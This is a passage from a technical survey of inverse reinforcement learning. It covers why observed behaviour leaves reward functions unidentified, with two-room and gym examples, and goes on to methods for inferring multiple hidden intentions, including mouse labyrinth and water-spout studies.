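| Neural network plus a number for every edge | 46.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 50.3 |

The separate numbers for individual pieces of road make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Some of them correct for errors in the map instead of reflecting preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned system therefore sent people on a long, narrow detour, while drivers went through the gate. The learned reward function corrected this with a large positive number for that piece of road.

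The number improves the route, but it doesn't mean that drivers enjoy the gate. If someone later fixed the map but kept the number, the program would overrate the road and could send people out of their way to use it.

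## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward function

The number learned for the gate in Nottingham was misleading because the map was wrong, but a correct map would not be enough to reveal what people want. Even if the observer knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, uses the correct behavioural model, and has watched long enough to be certain of the demonstrator's choice probabilities, infinitely many reward functions still fit the behaviour.

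### More unknowns than observations

Suppose that $\sigma$, the scale of the payoff shocks in softmax choice, is known and equal to 1. The choice probabilities then determine the differences between Q-values within each state, and nothing more:

$$\sigma\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a').$$

If every Q-value in a state rises by 10, the action probabilities stay the same, so the observer learns how much better one action is than another, but not how good it is to be in that state.

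Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count the degrees of freedom that behaviour leaves undetermined in a reward function. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to one, so the observer learns only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, and $n$ degrees of freedom remain. Rust's bus model has 90 mileage steps and two actions, so it would have 180 unknown rewards. Data on Zurcher could supply only 90 independent probabilities, leaving 90 degrees of freedom however much data there was. Rust avoided this by assuming that two costs determine all 180 rewards.

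Cao and colleagues also prove which reward functions fit. The observer can choose any value $V(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed behaviour. Any two reward functions that fit are related by potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')-h(s).$$

The potential $h$ can be any function of the state. The formula adds a bonus when the agent moves to a state with a high potential and subtracts it at the next step. Along a path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$, the agent gains $\gamma h(s_1)$ at the first step and loses the same amount, after discounting, at the second. Everything cancels except $-h(s_0)$, which the agent cannot change because it has already started in $s_0$.

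### Two rooms and a locked door

A person moves between two rooms, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each step that starts in room 2 gives a reward of 1, each step that starts in room 1 gives 0, and changing rooms reduces the reward by 0.1. Adding a potential of 0 in room 1 and 10 in room 2 changes the reward for leaving room 1 from −0.1 to −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 8.9. The reward for staying in room 2 changes from 1 to 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for leaving it changes from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9.1.

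The new rewards seem to describe someone who loves walking through the door in one direction, hates walking through it in the other, and does not care which room they are in, but the behaviour is the same. The logarithm of the observed probabilities, shown in the last column of the table, is a third reward function that fits. Rawat and Rust call it a trivial estimator because it fits any softmax behaviour perfectly.

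| | True reward | Shaped reward | Logarithm of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |
| Room 1, leave | −0.1 | 8.9 | −0.36 |
| Room 2, stay | 1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Room 2, leave | 0.9 | −9.1 | −1.34 |
| Chance of leaving room 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of staying in room 2 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Chance of pushing the door in room 1 once it is locked | 48% | 99.99% | 70% |

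The last row shows what happens if someone locks the door, so that trying to leave room 1 still carries a penalty of 0.1 but leads nowhere. Under the true reward, staying put is better, though a softmax person tries the door almost half the time because the penalty is small compared with the shocks. Under the shaped reward, every push earns 8.9 points, so a perfect optimiser would push the door for ever. Under the logarithmic reward, which amounts to a record of habits, the predicted behaviour is the same as before the door was locked.

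The shaped reward fails because it contains the old transition probabilities. It adds a bonus of 9 for reaching room 2, on the assumption that the person gets there and loses the bonus at the next step. A person behind a locked door collects the bonus repeatedly.

One could try to fix this by giving the bonus for arriving in room 2 instead of for attempting to get there. With rewards of the form $R(s,a,s')$, a failed push would earn no bonus, and potential shaping would leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. But the observer has never seen a push fail, so the data contain no information about the reward for a failed push.

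Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) generalise this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose the reward may depend on the next state, and some actions have different transition probabilities in the new environment. Then, whatever expected rewards we choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. Without further assumptions, even a small change in the environment can therefore make an inferred reward useless.

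### A reward known in advance

Economists often narrow the set with an anchor action, an action whose reward they claim to know in every state. This supplies $n$ numbers, exactly as many as are missing. If $a_s$ is the anchor in state $s$, the values satisfy

$$V(s)=R(s,a_s)-\sigma\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s'),$$

which is one linear equation for each state. The values then determine the remaining rewards.

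If staying put is the anchor action in the two rooms, and the observer knows that it earns 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2, the equations give the rooms values of 11.98 and 13.03. The reward for leaving room 1 is then −0.36 + 11.98 − 0.9 × 13.03, or about −0.1, which is correct.

But suppose the observer reasons that a person who stays put is doing nothing, and sets the reward for staying to 0 in both rooms. The value of room 2 becomes 3.03, and the reward for leaving room 1 comes out at 8.9. This is the shaped reward from the table. The model fits perfectly, but it predicts that the person will push a locked door for ever. Rawat and Rust warn that choosing an anchor is "far from innocuous" for this reason. Rust's bus model uses replacement as a similar anchor, by assuming that it costs the same at every mileage. If Zurcher in fact got more for a worn engine with fewer miles on it, the difference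 would be included in the estimated running costs.

Another common restriction is that rewards depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's original method, which leaves $n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues show that this restriction can identify the reward up to a constant, but does not always do so. Suppose a person alternates between home and work whatever they do, and chooses only how to travel. Adding 1 to every reward at home and subtracting 1/0.9 from every reward at work does not change their behaviour, since the two amounts cancel after discounting. If transitions are deterministic, the reward can be identified only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions in some third state lead to them, or if a chain of such links connects them. Home and work are not linked, because no state offers a choice between them.

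The assumption that rewards depend only on the state can be tested against the data. There are usually more observed probabilities than unknown rewards, and often no reward function of this kind fits them all. An anchor cannot be tested this way, because some reward function fits the data whatever number the observer assumes.

### A second environment or a different degree of patience

We can also separate the true reward from the alternatives by watching the same person in both versions of the two rooms, with the door open and with it locked. A person who tries the locked door 48% of the time cannot have the shaped reward or the logarithmic one. In this example, behaviour in the two versions determines all four rewards up to a constant, which doesn't matter because adding the same number to every reward never changes a choice.

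Watching two people who want the same things but have different discount factors can also be enough. Suppose a second person has the true reward but cares only about the present step. Even with the door open, this person tries to leave room 1 only 48% of the time, because the reward in room 2 comes too late to count. With the shaped reward, the same person would leave 99.99% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove that two settings identify the reward up to a constant if adding a constant is the only change to it that is a potential shaping in both. This usually holds when actions have sufficiently varied effects. However, recovering the reward requires solving a system of linear equations, and if the settings are too similar, small errors in the observed probabilities cause large errors in the rewards. With the door fully locked, the shaped reward for trying to leave is 9 points too high.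 If the door instead jams one time in a hundred, it is only 0.09 points too high, and the observer needs far more data to notice.

A deadline can also identify the reward, without a second person or environment. Extending a result by Kim and colleagues, Cao and colleagues show that behaviour up to a known final step often identifies a reward that does not change over time. Suppose nothing the person does in the two rooms matters after a certain step. At the last step the person leaves room 1 with probability 48%, so leaving is worth 0.1 less than staying. One step earlier the probability is 69%, so the log-odds of leaving are 0.8 instead of −0.1. The difference of 0.9 is the discounted advantage of spending the final step in room 2, so the reward in room 2 must be 1. The observer needs to see many runs to the end and to know what, if anything, the person gains from the room they finish in.

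All of these methods require the reward to stay the same while something else varies, but it may not. A second person may differ from the first in taste as well as in patience, and someone who pushes at a locked door may be annoyed by it. The data from the two rooms allow a partial check, because two people supply four independent probabilities and there are only three unknown differences between rewards. The fourth probability may be inconsistent with the other three, which would rule out a shared reward. But it may also fit by coincidence, in which case the inferred reward describes neither person.

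The discount factor is often unknown. The logarithmic reward in the table fits for every value of $\gamma$, including zero, so behaviour in one environment cannot by itself reveal whether a person looks ahead. Rust could reject a short-sighted model of Zurcher only by restricting the form of the running costs. With a separate reward for every mileage and action, the short-sighted model would have fitted perfectly.

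Recent work replaces specific formulas with weaker restrictions. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) derives the discount factor from restrictions on payoffs, including shape restrictions that economic theory suggests. For bus engines, a shape restriction might be that running costs never fall as mileage rises. Rawat and Rust also cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing several experts with different planning horizons identifies both their rewards and their discount factors.

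### Environments chosen by the observer

An observer who can choose the environments needs surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a perfectly optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. Doubling all the rewards, or adding the same number to each, would leave its behaviour unchanged in every possible environment. Amin and Singh therefore treat these as different units for the same reward, and set the worst state to 0 and the best to 1. (With softmax choices and a known $\sigma$, the scale is identified too.)

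If the observer can set the transition probabilities freely, the method has two stages. The observer first finds the best state with a knockout tournament. The observer pairs the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair, which shows which one it prefers. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

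In each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent choose between staying there for good and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. Suppose a state is worth 0.3, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. The agent takes a gamble with a 50% chance of the best state, refuses one with a 25% chance and takes one with a 37.5% chance. Each choice halves the range in which the reward can lie, and again one environment can test all the states at once. With 100 states, it takes seven environments to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to measure the rest to within 0.01. In general, the number of environments grows like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and an accuracy of $\varepsilon$.

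Nobody has that much control over the surroundings of a person or a mouse, so Amin and Singh also consider an observer who can only add walls to a maze. In one of their examples, an agent always takes a shortest path to a cell $x$, and the path passes through a cell $y$. The agent may have chosen that path because of $y$, or $y$ may be worth nothing to it. The observer can add walls that make the agent choose between the two cells. If the agent prefers $y$ at 4 steps to $x$ at 11, and the discount factor is 0.9, then $y$ must be worth at least $0.9^7$, or about 48%, as much as $x$.

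Amin and Singh's algorithm keeps the set of all rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far. It chooses the maze that is guaranteed to remove the largest part of this set, however the agent responds. This greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy to remove nearly as much. They tested it on simulated grids of 100 cells, where one cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With the best single-maze method they found, the largest error on any cell averaged more than 5 points, but they recovered the rewards much more accurately with repeated experiments.

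The method requires an optimal agent whose goals stay the same from maze to maze. An agent that makes occasional mistakes would sometimes choose wrongly in the tournament or the gamble, and the search would then discard the true value.

### Whether the ambiguity matters

How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a test. They treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps each reward function to the data it would produce, and a use as a function $g$ that maps each reward function to the result someone needs, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient for that use if

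$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

Data are sufficient for a use if any two reward functions they cannot separate lead to the same result in that use. Suppose we want to program a robot to take the person's place in the two rooms with the door open. The true and the shaped reward both make it go to room 2 and stay there, so softmax data are sufficient. The same data are not sufficient for a robot that has to work behind the locked door. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish copying a person's behaviour, where a wrong reward may do no harm, from finding out what the person wants.

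The same framework can compare data sources. The table covers rewards that depend only on the state and action, in one fixed environment, and leaves out steps that cannot happen there.

| Unlimited data on | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Softmax choices | Potential shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
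| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes everything except their order and sign |

Here "noisy" means that a person comparing two stretches of behaviour follows the softmax formula with a known $\sigma$. These comparisons reveal more about the reward function than choices do because a stretch can be as short as a single step, or even empty. If people prefer one step in room 2 to no step 73% of the time, that step is worth 1 point. Under the shaped reward, they would prefer it only 50% of the time.

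The last two rows show that noise makes comparisons more informative, which may seem backwards. A person who never errs picks the better option every time, whether it is better by 0.01 points or by 100, so their choices don't show the size of the difference. If they err according to the softmax formula, we can infer the size from how often they err. The size matters when the environment involves chance. For example, knowing that someone prefers A to B and B to C does not tell us whether they would give up B for a coin toss between A and C. According to Skalse and colleagues, this is why error-free comparisons, unlike most data sources, are not enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment.

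This advantage of noise depends on its exact form. If people make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how close the options are in value, the frequency of errors is little help in estimating the size of the difference. The results also assume unlimited data generated exactly as the model describes, and Skalse and colleagues expect neither assumption to hold in practice.

Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other does not. But within one environment, most sources rule out similar reward functions, so a second source may add little. In the two rooms, asking the person to compare whole episodes that all start in room 1 would not separate the true reward from the shaped one, because the bonuses cancel in the comparison just as they do in behaviour. Seeing what the person does when the door is locked would separate them.

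### When people change their minds

If the door stays open, the shaped reward at least leads to the right policy. This depends on exponential discounting, the form used so far. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, where a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that under hyperbolic discounting, behaviour may not determine even the right policy in the same environment.

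In one example, a person can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. They can then either go home or exercise, which has a reward of −16 followed by a reward of 30 one step later. With $k=1$, rewards now, one step away and two steps away have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before the person buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they are at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

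Optimality can then mean three things. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naïve person expects to stick to the plan and buys the membership, but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and doesn't buy the membership. Exponential discounting is the only form of discounting under which the ranking of two plans never changes as time passes, so with it all three would do the same thing.

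Suppose the observer knows that the person is naïve and chooses by the softmax formula. Two quite different reward functions then fit:

| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefit | 30 | 0 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |

The alternative reward function describes someone who likes buying memberships, mildly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. Under both reward functions, buying at the start is worth 1 point more than going home, and exercising at the gym is worth 1 point less than going home. So the person buys the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time.

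A helper advising this person would give opposite advice under the two rewards. If the helper thinks exponential discounting with $\gamma=0.9$ would serve the person best, exercising is worth −16 + 27 = 11 under the true reward and −1 under the rival. The helper cannot resolve this by deferring to the plan the person made at the start, because that plan also depends on the reward. A resolute person exercises under the true reward and goes home under the rival.

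Skalse and Abate prove that this is the usual situation for all three kinds of person. In almost all environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting with $\gamma$, unless the next step has exactly the weight $\gamma$ relative to the present one. If the next step does have that weight but later ones do not follow the exponential pattern, this still happens in some environments.

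The theorem concerns an observer who knows nothing about the reward beyond what behaviour reveals. In the gym example, an observer who also knows that the membership costs 1 point and that going home is worth nothing can rule out the rival reward, leaving the true reward as the only one that fits. But the observer has also assumed that the person is naïve, and it is harder to find out how well a person knows themselves than what a membership costs.

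### Predictions that do not need the reward

Many economists want to predict how people will react to a change and don't need the reward function itself. Such a prediction, called a counterfactual, is identified if it is the same under every reward function that fits the data. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and by van der Laan and colleagues (2026) showing that some counterfactuals are identified even though the reward function is not.

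The shaping formula shows why. If the reward in room 2 falls by 0.5, subtracting 0.5 from both the true and the shaped reward for that room leaves them related by the same potential, so they still predict the same behaviour. Under either reward, the advantage of leaving room 1 over staying there falls from 0.89 to 0.44 for a perfect optimiser. The two rewards also predict the same behaviour if someone removes an option, provided the remaining actions work as before. If the locked door meant that the person could no longer even try to leave, all three reward functions in the earlier table would predict that the person stays.

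Other changes bring the ambiguity back. If the observer knows only that the rewards in room 2 will halve, the prediction depends on which reward function is correct, because halving changes a reward of 1 but not a reward of 0. Changing the transition probabilities can have the same effect, as the locked door did.

An observer could therefore predict how Zurcher would respond to a rise in engine prices without knowing his running costs, but would need to know those costs to predict how he would respond to new routes on which the buses cover more miles each month. Even the first prediction requires knowing the discount factor and the dollar value of a unit of the payoff shocks.

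When a prediction is not identified, a modest assumption may still limit it. Suppose the observer of the two rooms knows only that trying the door is never more pleasant in itself than sitting still. Then the person will try the locked door at most half the time. This rules out the shaped reward's 99.99% and the logarithmic reward's 70%, although the observer still does not know what either room is worth. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* cites research from 2026 that uses equalities and inequalities of this kind to bound counterfactuals in dynamic choice models.

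Most results on counterfactuals depend on a particular set of assumptions, so a researcher who changes one has to redo the proof. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) avoids this for situations where several people's decisions affect one another. Its method takes any existing result about what the data reveal about the model's parameters and uses it to derive what the data reveal about the counterfactual.

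## Behaviour that comes from several hidden intentions

The methods so far assume that a single reward function explains all the observed behaviour. This assumption can fail when the records come from several types of people, each with a different goal that stays fixed. It can also fail when one demonstrator switches between intentions during a recording, as a mouse does when it looks for water and later goes home.

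Ignoring the mixture leads to wrong predictions. Suppose half the people in a town prefer café A by 2.2 points and the other half prefer café B by the same amount. With softmax choice at $\alpha=1$, the first type goes to A 90% of the time and the second type 10% of the time, so A gets half of all lunches. An observer who fits one reward function concludes that everyone is indifferent between the cafés. If A raises its prices and becomes one point less attractive, this observer predicts its share will drop to 27%. It actually drops only to 40%, because the first type still prefers A by 1.2 points.

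### One lunch, two lunches, three lunches

An observer who sees only one lunch per person cannot detect the two types, because half the people are at A and half are at B, as if everyone were identical and tossed a coin. Seeing one lunch per person after the price rise does not reveal the types either, because identical people who respond weakly to prices, with $\alpha=0.39$, would also give A a 40% share. The same problem arises when people rate language-model answers and each person makes only one comparison.

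Two lunches per person are enough to rule out the possibility that everyone tosses a coin, because then 25% of people would go to A both times, while with the two types 41% do. The observer still can't tell what the types are, because other mixtures would produce the same figures, as with the two-day café records earlier.

Three lunches let the observer calculate the types. Let $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ be the shares of people who go to A on one given day, on two given days and on all three. If there are two types, and each person's choices are independent from day to day, the types' probabilities of choosing A are the two solutions of

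$$(m_2-m_1^2)\,p^2-(m_3-m_1m_2)\,p+(m_1m_3-m_2^2)=0.$$

For the two types above, this becomes $0.16p^2-0.16p+0.0144=0$, whose solutions are 0.9 and 0.1. If everyone chooses by tossing a coin, all three coefficients are zero, because there is no second type. If the types are similar, the coefficients are close to zero, and small errors in the counts change the solutions a lot. With types that choose A 55% and 45% of the time, the first coefficient is 0.0025, and chance typically shifts it by more than that in a sample of 1,000 people.

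Economists need such results for dynamic choices, where circumstances change and past decisions affect later ones. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009) show that the types in such a mixture can be identified if the data cover enough periods per person, the observed circumstances vary enough, and the types respond differently to that variation.

In the café example with three types of people, the observer needs five lunches per person if every day is the same. The observer may need fewer if prices change, because two types that behave alike at normal prices may choose differently when A becomes expensive. Rain would add no information if it changed nobody's choice.

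Habit can look like a difference in type. Suppose everyone is identical, picks a café at random on the first day, and then returns to the previous day's café 82% of the time. As in the town with two types, 41% of people go to A on both of the first two days. On the third day, 82% of them return to A, compared with 89% in that town. Rust faced a similar question with the newer buses. When habits and types may both be present, the observer needs longer records to tell them apart.

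Even with unlimited data, the observer can identify the types only up to relabelling. The equation gives 0.9 and 0.1 but doesn't determine which of them is "type 1". With $M$ types, there are $M!$ ways to assign the labels, all of which fit the data equally well. The choice of labels doesn't affect predictions for the whole town, but it can distort the averages for individual types. If a Bayesian sampling program swaps the labels halfway through its run, the average for each type will be 0.5, although neither type has that value.

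Labels also cause problems in simulations when researchers compare the learned reward functions with the true ones. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) makes this comparison by computing a minimum-cost matching between the two sets.

### Sorting people by what they want

To learn a reward function for each type from unlabelled trajectories, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, use expectation-maximisation (EM), as Kwon and colleagues did for latent MDPs. The observer starts with a guess at the $K$ reward functions and the share $w_k$ of each type. In the expectation step, the probability that trajectory $i$ comes from type $k$ is

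$$b_i(k)=\frac{w_k\prod_t \pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\sum_j w_j\prod_t \pi_j(a_{it}\mid s_{it})},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the softmax policy for reward function $R_k$. Unlike in a latent MDP, all types live in the same environment, so the transition probabilities cancel and the policies remain.

In the maximisation step, the new share of each type is its average probability over all trajectories. The observer then solves a separate IRL problem for each type:

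$$R_k=\arg\max_R\sum_i b_i(k)\sum_t\log\pi_R(a_{it}\mid s_{it}).$$

A trajectory that has a 70% chance of belonging to a type counts as 0.7 of a trajectory in that type's problem.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that the second step can use any of several IRL methods. A method that adjusts the reward by gradient ascent on the likelihood worked well, and they used the approach to learn a human driver's preferences in a simple motorway simulator. Once the clusters are learned, an observer can quickly recognise the intention behind a new trajectory by computing $b_i(k)$ instead of learning a new reward function.

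As with latent MDPs, EM can converge to a poor local optimum. To reduce this risk, Snoswell and colleagues first cluster the demonstrations by features such as how much time a driver spends in each lane. They prove that this starting point is close to the best solution if the types behave differently enough.

Sorting demonstrations by intention is harder when different intentions produce some of the same behaviour. Commuters and tourists may take the same road out of town, and a record that ends before their routes split contains little evidence about which is which. According to *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations*, earlier methods for unlabelled data cannot recover the reward functions when intentions share demonstrations.

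### Leaving the number of types open

The EM method requires the observer to choose $K$ in advance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) describes an alternative that combines Bayesian IRL with a Dirichlet process mixture, a prior that allows any number of types. Each trajectory still has a single reward function, but a new trajectory can belong to a new type.

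This prior is usually pictured as a Chinese restaurant process, in which customers (trajectories) arrive one by one and prefer crowded tables (types). If the observer has seen $n$ trajectories and $n_k$ belong to type $k$, the next one joins that type with prior probability $n_k/(n+c)$ and starts a new type with probability $c/(n+c)$. With $c=1$ and ten trajectories split 7 to 3, the probabilities are 7/11 and 3/11 for the existing types and 1/11 for a new one. The observer multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the new trajectory under that type. For a new type, this likelihood is averaged over all possible reward functions. A trajectory that fits neither existing type will therefore probably start its own.

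*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same process with neural networks. All types share one network that turns the state into features, and each type has its own smaller network that turns those features into rewards. Types with few trajectories can then benefit from features learned from the others.

The observer no longer has to choose $K$, but the result still depends on $c$. With $c=1$, the expected number of types under the prior is about 5 for 100 trajectories and about 10 for 10,000. The prior therefore makes small extra clusters more likely as the number of trajectories grows, even if the number of real types is fixed.

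### A chain of intentions

A mouse that drinks and then goes home has two intentions in one trajectory, so sorting whole trajectories cannot separate them. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) divides each trajectory into segments using hierarchical inverse Q-learning. In the model, a hidden Markov chain selects one of $K$ reward functions at every step. If the animal has intention $i$ now, it has intention $j$ at the next step with probability $\Lambda_{ij}$. If the intention never changes, the model reduces to fixed types.

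Learning again uses EM, but the expectation step now estimates the intention at every time step from the actions before and after it. Suppose a walker turns left with probability 0.9 under the first intention and 0.2 under the second. The two intentions are equally likely at the start, and the walker keeps the current one at each time step with probability 0.9. The walker turns left, then right, then left again. After the right turn, the probability that the walker has the first intention is 28%. After the second left turn, the probability that the walker had the first intention during the right turn rises to 54%, because the right turn now looks more like a slip.

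The maximisation step re-estimates $\Lambda_{ij}$ as the expected number of moves from intention $i$ to intention $j$, divided by the expected number of steps that start with intention $i$. It then assigns steps to each intention at random, using the probabilities from the expectation step, and solves one IRL problem per intention.

Zhu and colleagues solve these problems with inverse Q-learning, which is much faster than maximum entropy IRL. The program counts how often the animal took each action in each state, takes the logarithm of these frequencies, and subtracts the discounted value of what follows. It then solves a set of linear equations for the rewards, so it does not have to solve a new MDP for every trial reward function. The equations determine only how much the rewards of actions in the same state differ, so the ambiguity of potential shaping remains.

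The model also assumes that the animal never anticipates a switch, since the Q-values for each intention describe an agent that expects to keep that intention forever. A mouse that drinks now because it plans to leave soon violates this assumption.

The intentions are detectable because they persist. If the walker chose a new intention at random before every step, regardless of the last one, the probability of each turn would be a fixed average of its probabilities under the two policies. A single policy with those averaged probabilities would produce the same data. Likewise, in the lunch example, when each person was seen at only one lunch, identical people tossing coins produced the same data as two types of people.

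### Thirsty mice and changing spouts

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. One group was short of water and could drink at a port inside the labyrinth. The other group got enough water elsewhere and had no port. After grouping similar paths, they had 200 trajectories from the first group and 207 from the second, and kept 20% of each for testing.

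They settled on two intentions for each group. In the thirsty mice, one intention led straight to the water port and the other led back to the entrance, where the mice stayed. The first was more likely at the start of a trajectory and the second later, which makes sense if the mice drink and then lose interest.

The second dataset came from nine mice that chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse did well enough, the researchers swapped the spouts. The dataset had 64 sessions with an average of about 87 choices each. Because the mouse could not see which spout was working, Zhu and colleagues defined the state by its last three choices and their results. They described three intentions:

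| Intention | After a reward | After no reward | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Usually stays | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Usually stays | Stays or switches about equally often | 64% |
| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

Mice explored mostly just after a swap, and only for a few choices. They were more likely to explore after a swap if they had probably been exploiting just before it. Zhu and colleagues therefore interpret exploration, unlike the disengaged intention, as deliberate testing by a mouse that understands the task.

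To compare intentions across mice, the researchers needed each label to refer to a similar intention in every mouse. They first fitted the model to all nine mice together, then used the result as the starting point for fitting it to each mouse separately. This keeps similar intentions under the same label as long as the mice do not differ too much.

### How much better the predictions are

In both datasets, models with several intentions predicted held-out behaviour better than models with one, although Zhu and colleagues show the gain only in graphs. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), a later paper from the same group, gives numbers for the labyrinth. It replaces the Markov chain with a small neural network that retains information from earlier steps. The table shows the model's average log-likelihood per step on held-out data and the corresponding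 probability of the action the mouse took. Guessing among the four actions would give 25%.

| Number of intentions | Log-likelihood per step | Typical probability of the actual action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

These scores may exaggerate the gain, because the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. In an extreme case, a mouse turns left or right at random. A model with an "always left" intention and an "always right" intention could score perfectly if the network received each turn as input before selecting the intention, even though the turns are unpredictable.

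A model without this feature gives a more cautious estimate of the improvement over a single reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a switch depend on the current intention and location, and let the rewards depend on recent locations. For example, a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the port is likely to look for something else. Sheng and colleagues report a score of −0.73 for this model on the same recordings, or about 48%. Some of the improvement therefore seems real, though the two models also differ in other ways.

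Zhu and colleagues also conclude that intentions change in steps rather than smoothly. Their method predicted the mice's behaviour better than dynamic IRL, in which the weights of several goals drift gradually. But in a simulated test, their method also did better when both models had only one intention, so part of its advantage there came from how it solves the IRL problem. For the labyrinth, they ran each version of their method from ten starting points and kept the run with the best score on the test data, which makes the reported scores somewhat too favourable.

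Better predictions show that the mice followed several policies, but they do not show that each policy serves a goal. As the previous section explained, if every state and action can have its own reward, then every softmax policy has a reward function that fits it. Moving the water port would be a better test. A mouse that wants water should change its route after finding the new port, while a mouse that follows a habit should keep going to the old one.

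### How many intentions to allow

On the data used for fitting, a larger number of intentions can always do at least as well as a smaller one. Researchers therefore either test each model on held-out data or subtract something for complexity. Zhu and colleagues use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\text{BIC}=p\log n-2\log L,$$

where $p$ is the number of free parameters, $n$ is the number of observations and $L$ is the likelihood. The model with the lowest value wins. In the spout task there are 64 possible states with two actions each, so a third intention adds 64 choice probabilities and five parameters for the chain. With about 5,600 choices, it has to raise the log-likelihood by about 300, which means making each actual choice about 5% more probable on average.

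The two approaches can disagree. In the labyrinth, the held-out score kept rising as Zhu and colleagues added intentions, while the BIC was best with two. In the spout task, two and three intentions looked similarly reasonable under the BIC, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because it was easier to interpret biologically. Sheng and colleagues used three intentions for the thirsty mice in the labyrinth, adding exploration to water-seeking and going home. They chose three partly because the held-out score rose less after that. So the number of intentions in these studies depends partly on what the researchers find useful.

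A model with too many intentions may split one real intention into two with nearly the same policy. The data then can't determine how often each copy occurs, and each reward function is estimated from fewer observations. Zhu and colleagues note that Dirichlet process mixtures tend to create such copies within a trajectory and switch rapidly between them. A "sticky" version of the prior favours staying with the same intention, but it takes much more computation.

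Sheng and colleagues saw a similar effect in recordings of people operating a robot arm. With four intentions, the segments corresponded to approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. With five or more, the held-out score still improved, but some of the new segments were only brief adjustments of the gripper.

Extra intentions can also make up for something else the model lacks. In one of Sheng and colleagues' simulations, an agent with only two intentions heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time it hits a barrier. Its chance of switching intentions therefore depends on a hidden count of barriers. A Markov chain has no such count, so it could imitate the growing frustration only with extra hidden states that share the same reward, such as "calm and heading for the goal" and "frustrated and heading for the goal".

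The spout task may have the same problem. A mouse that remembers its last ten choices may act differently in two situations that the model treats as identical because the last three choices were the same. The model can attribute this difference only to chance or a change of intention, even if the mouse wanted water throughout and had changed its mind about which spout was working.

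## A demonstrator whose beliefs are hidden too

Most of the methods so far assume that the demonstrator knows how the world works, so they cannot model a mouse that changes its mind about which spout is working. If the demonstrator may be mistaken or uncertain, the observer has to infer its beliefs and rewards together, and an error in one can hide an error in the other.

### Belief multiplied by dislike

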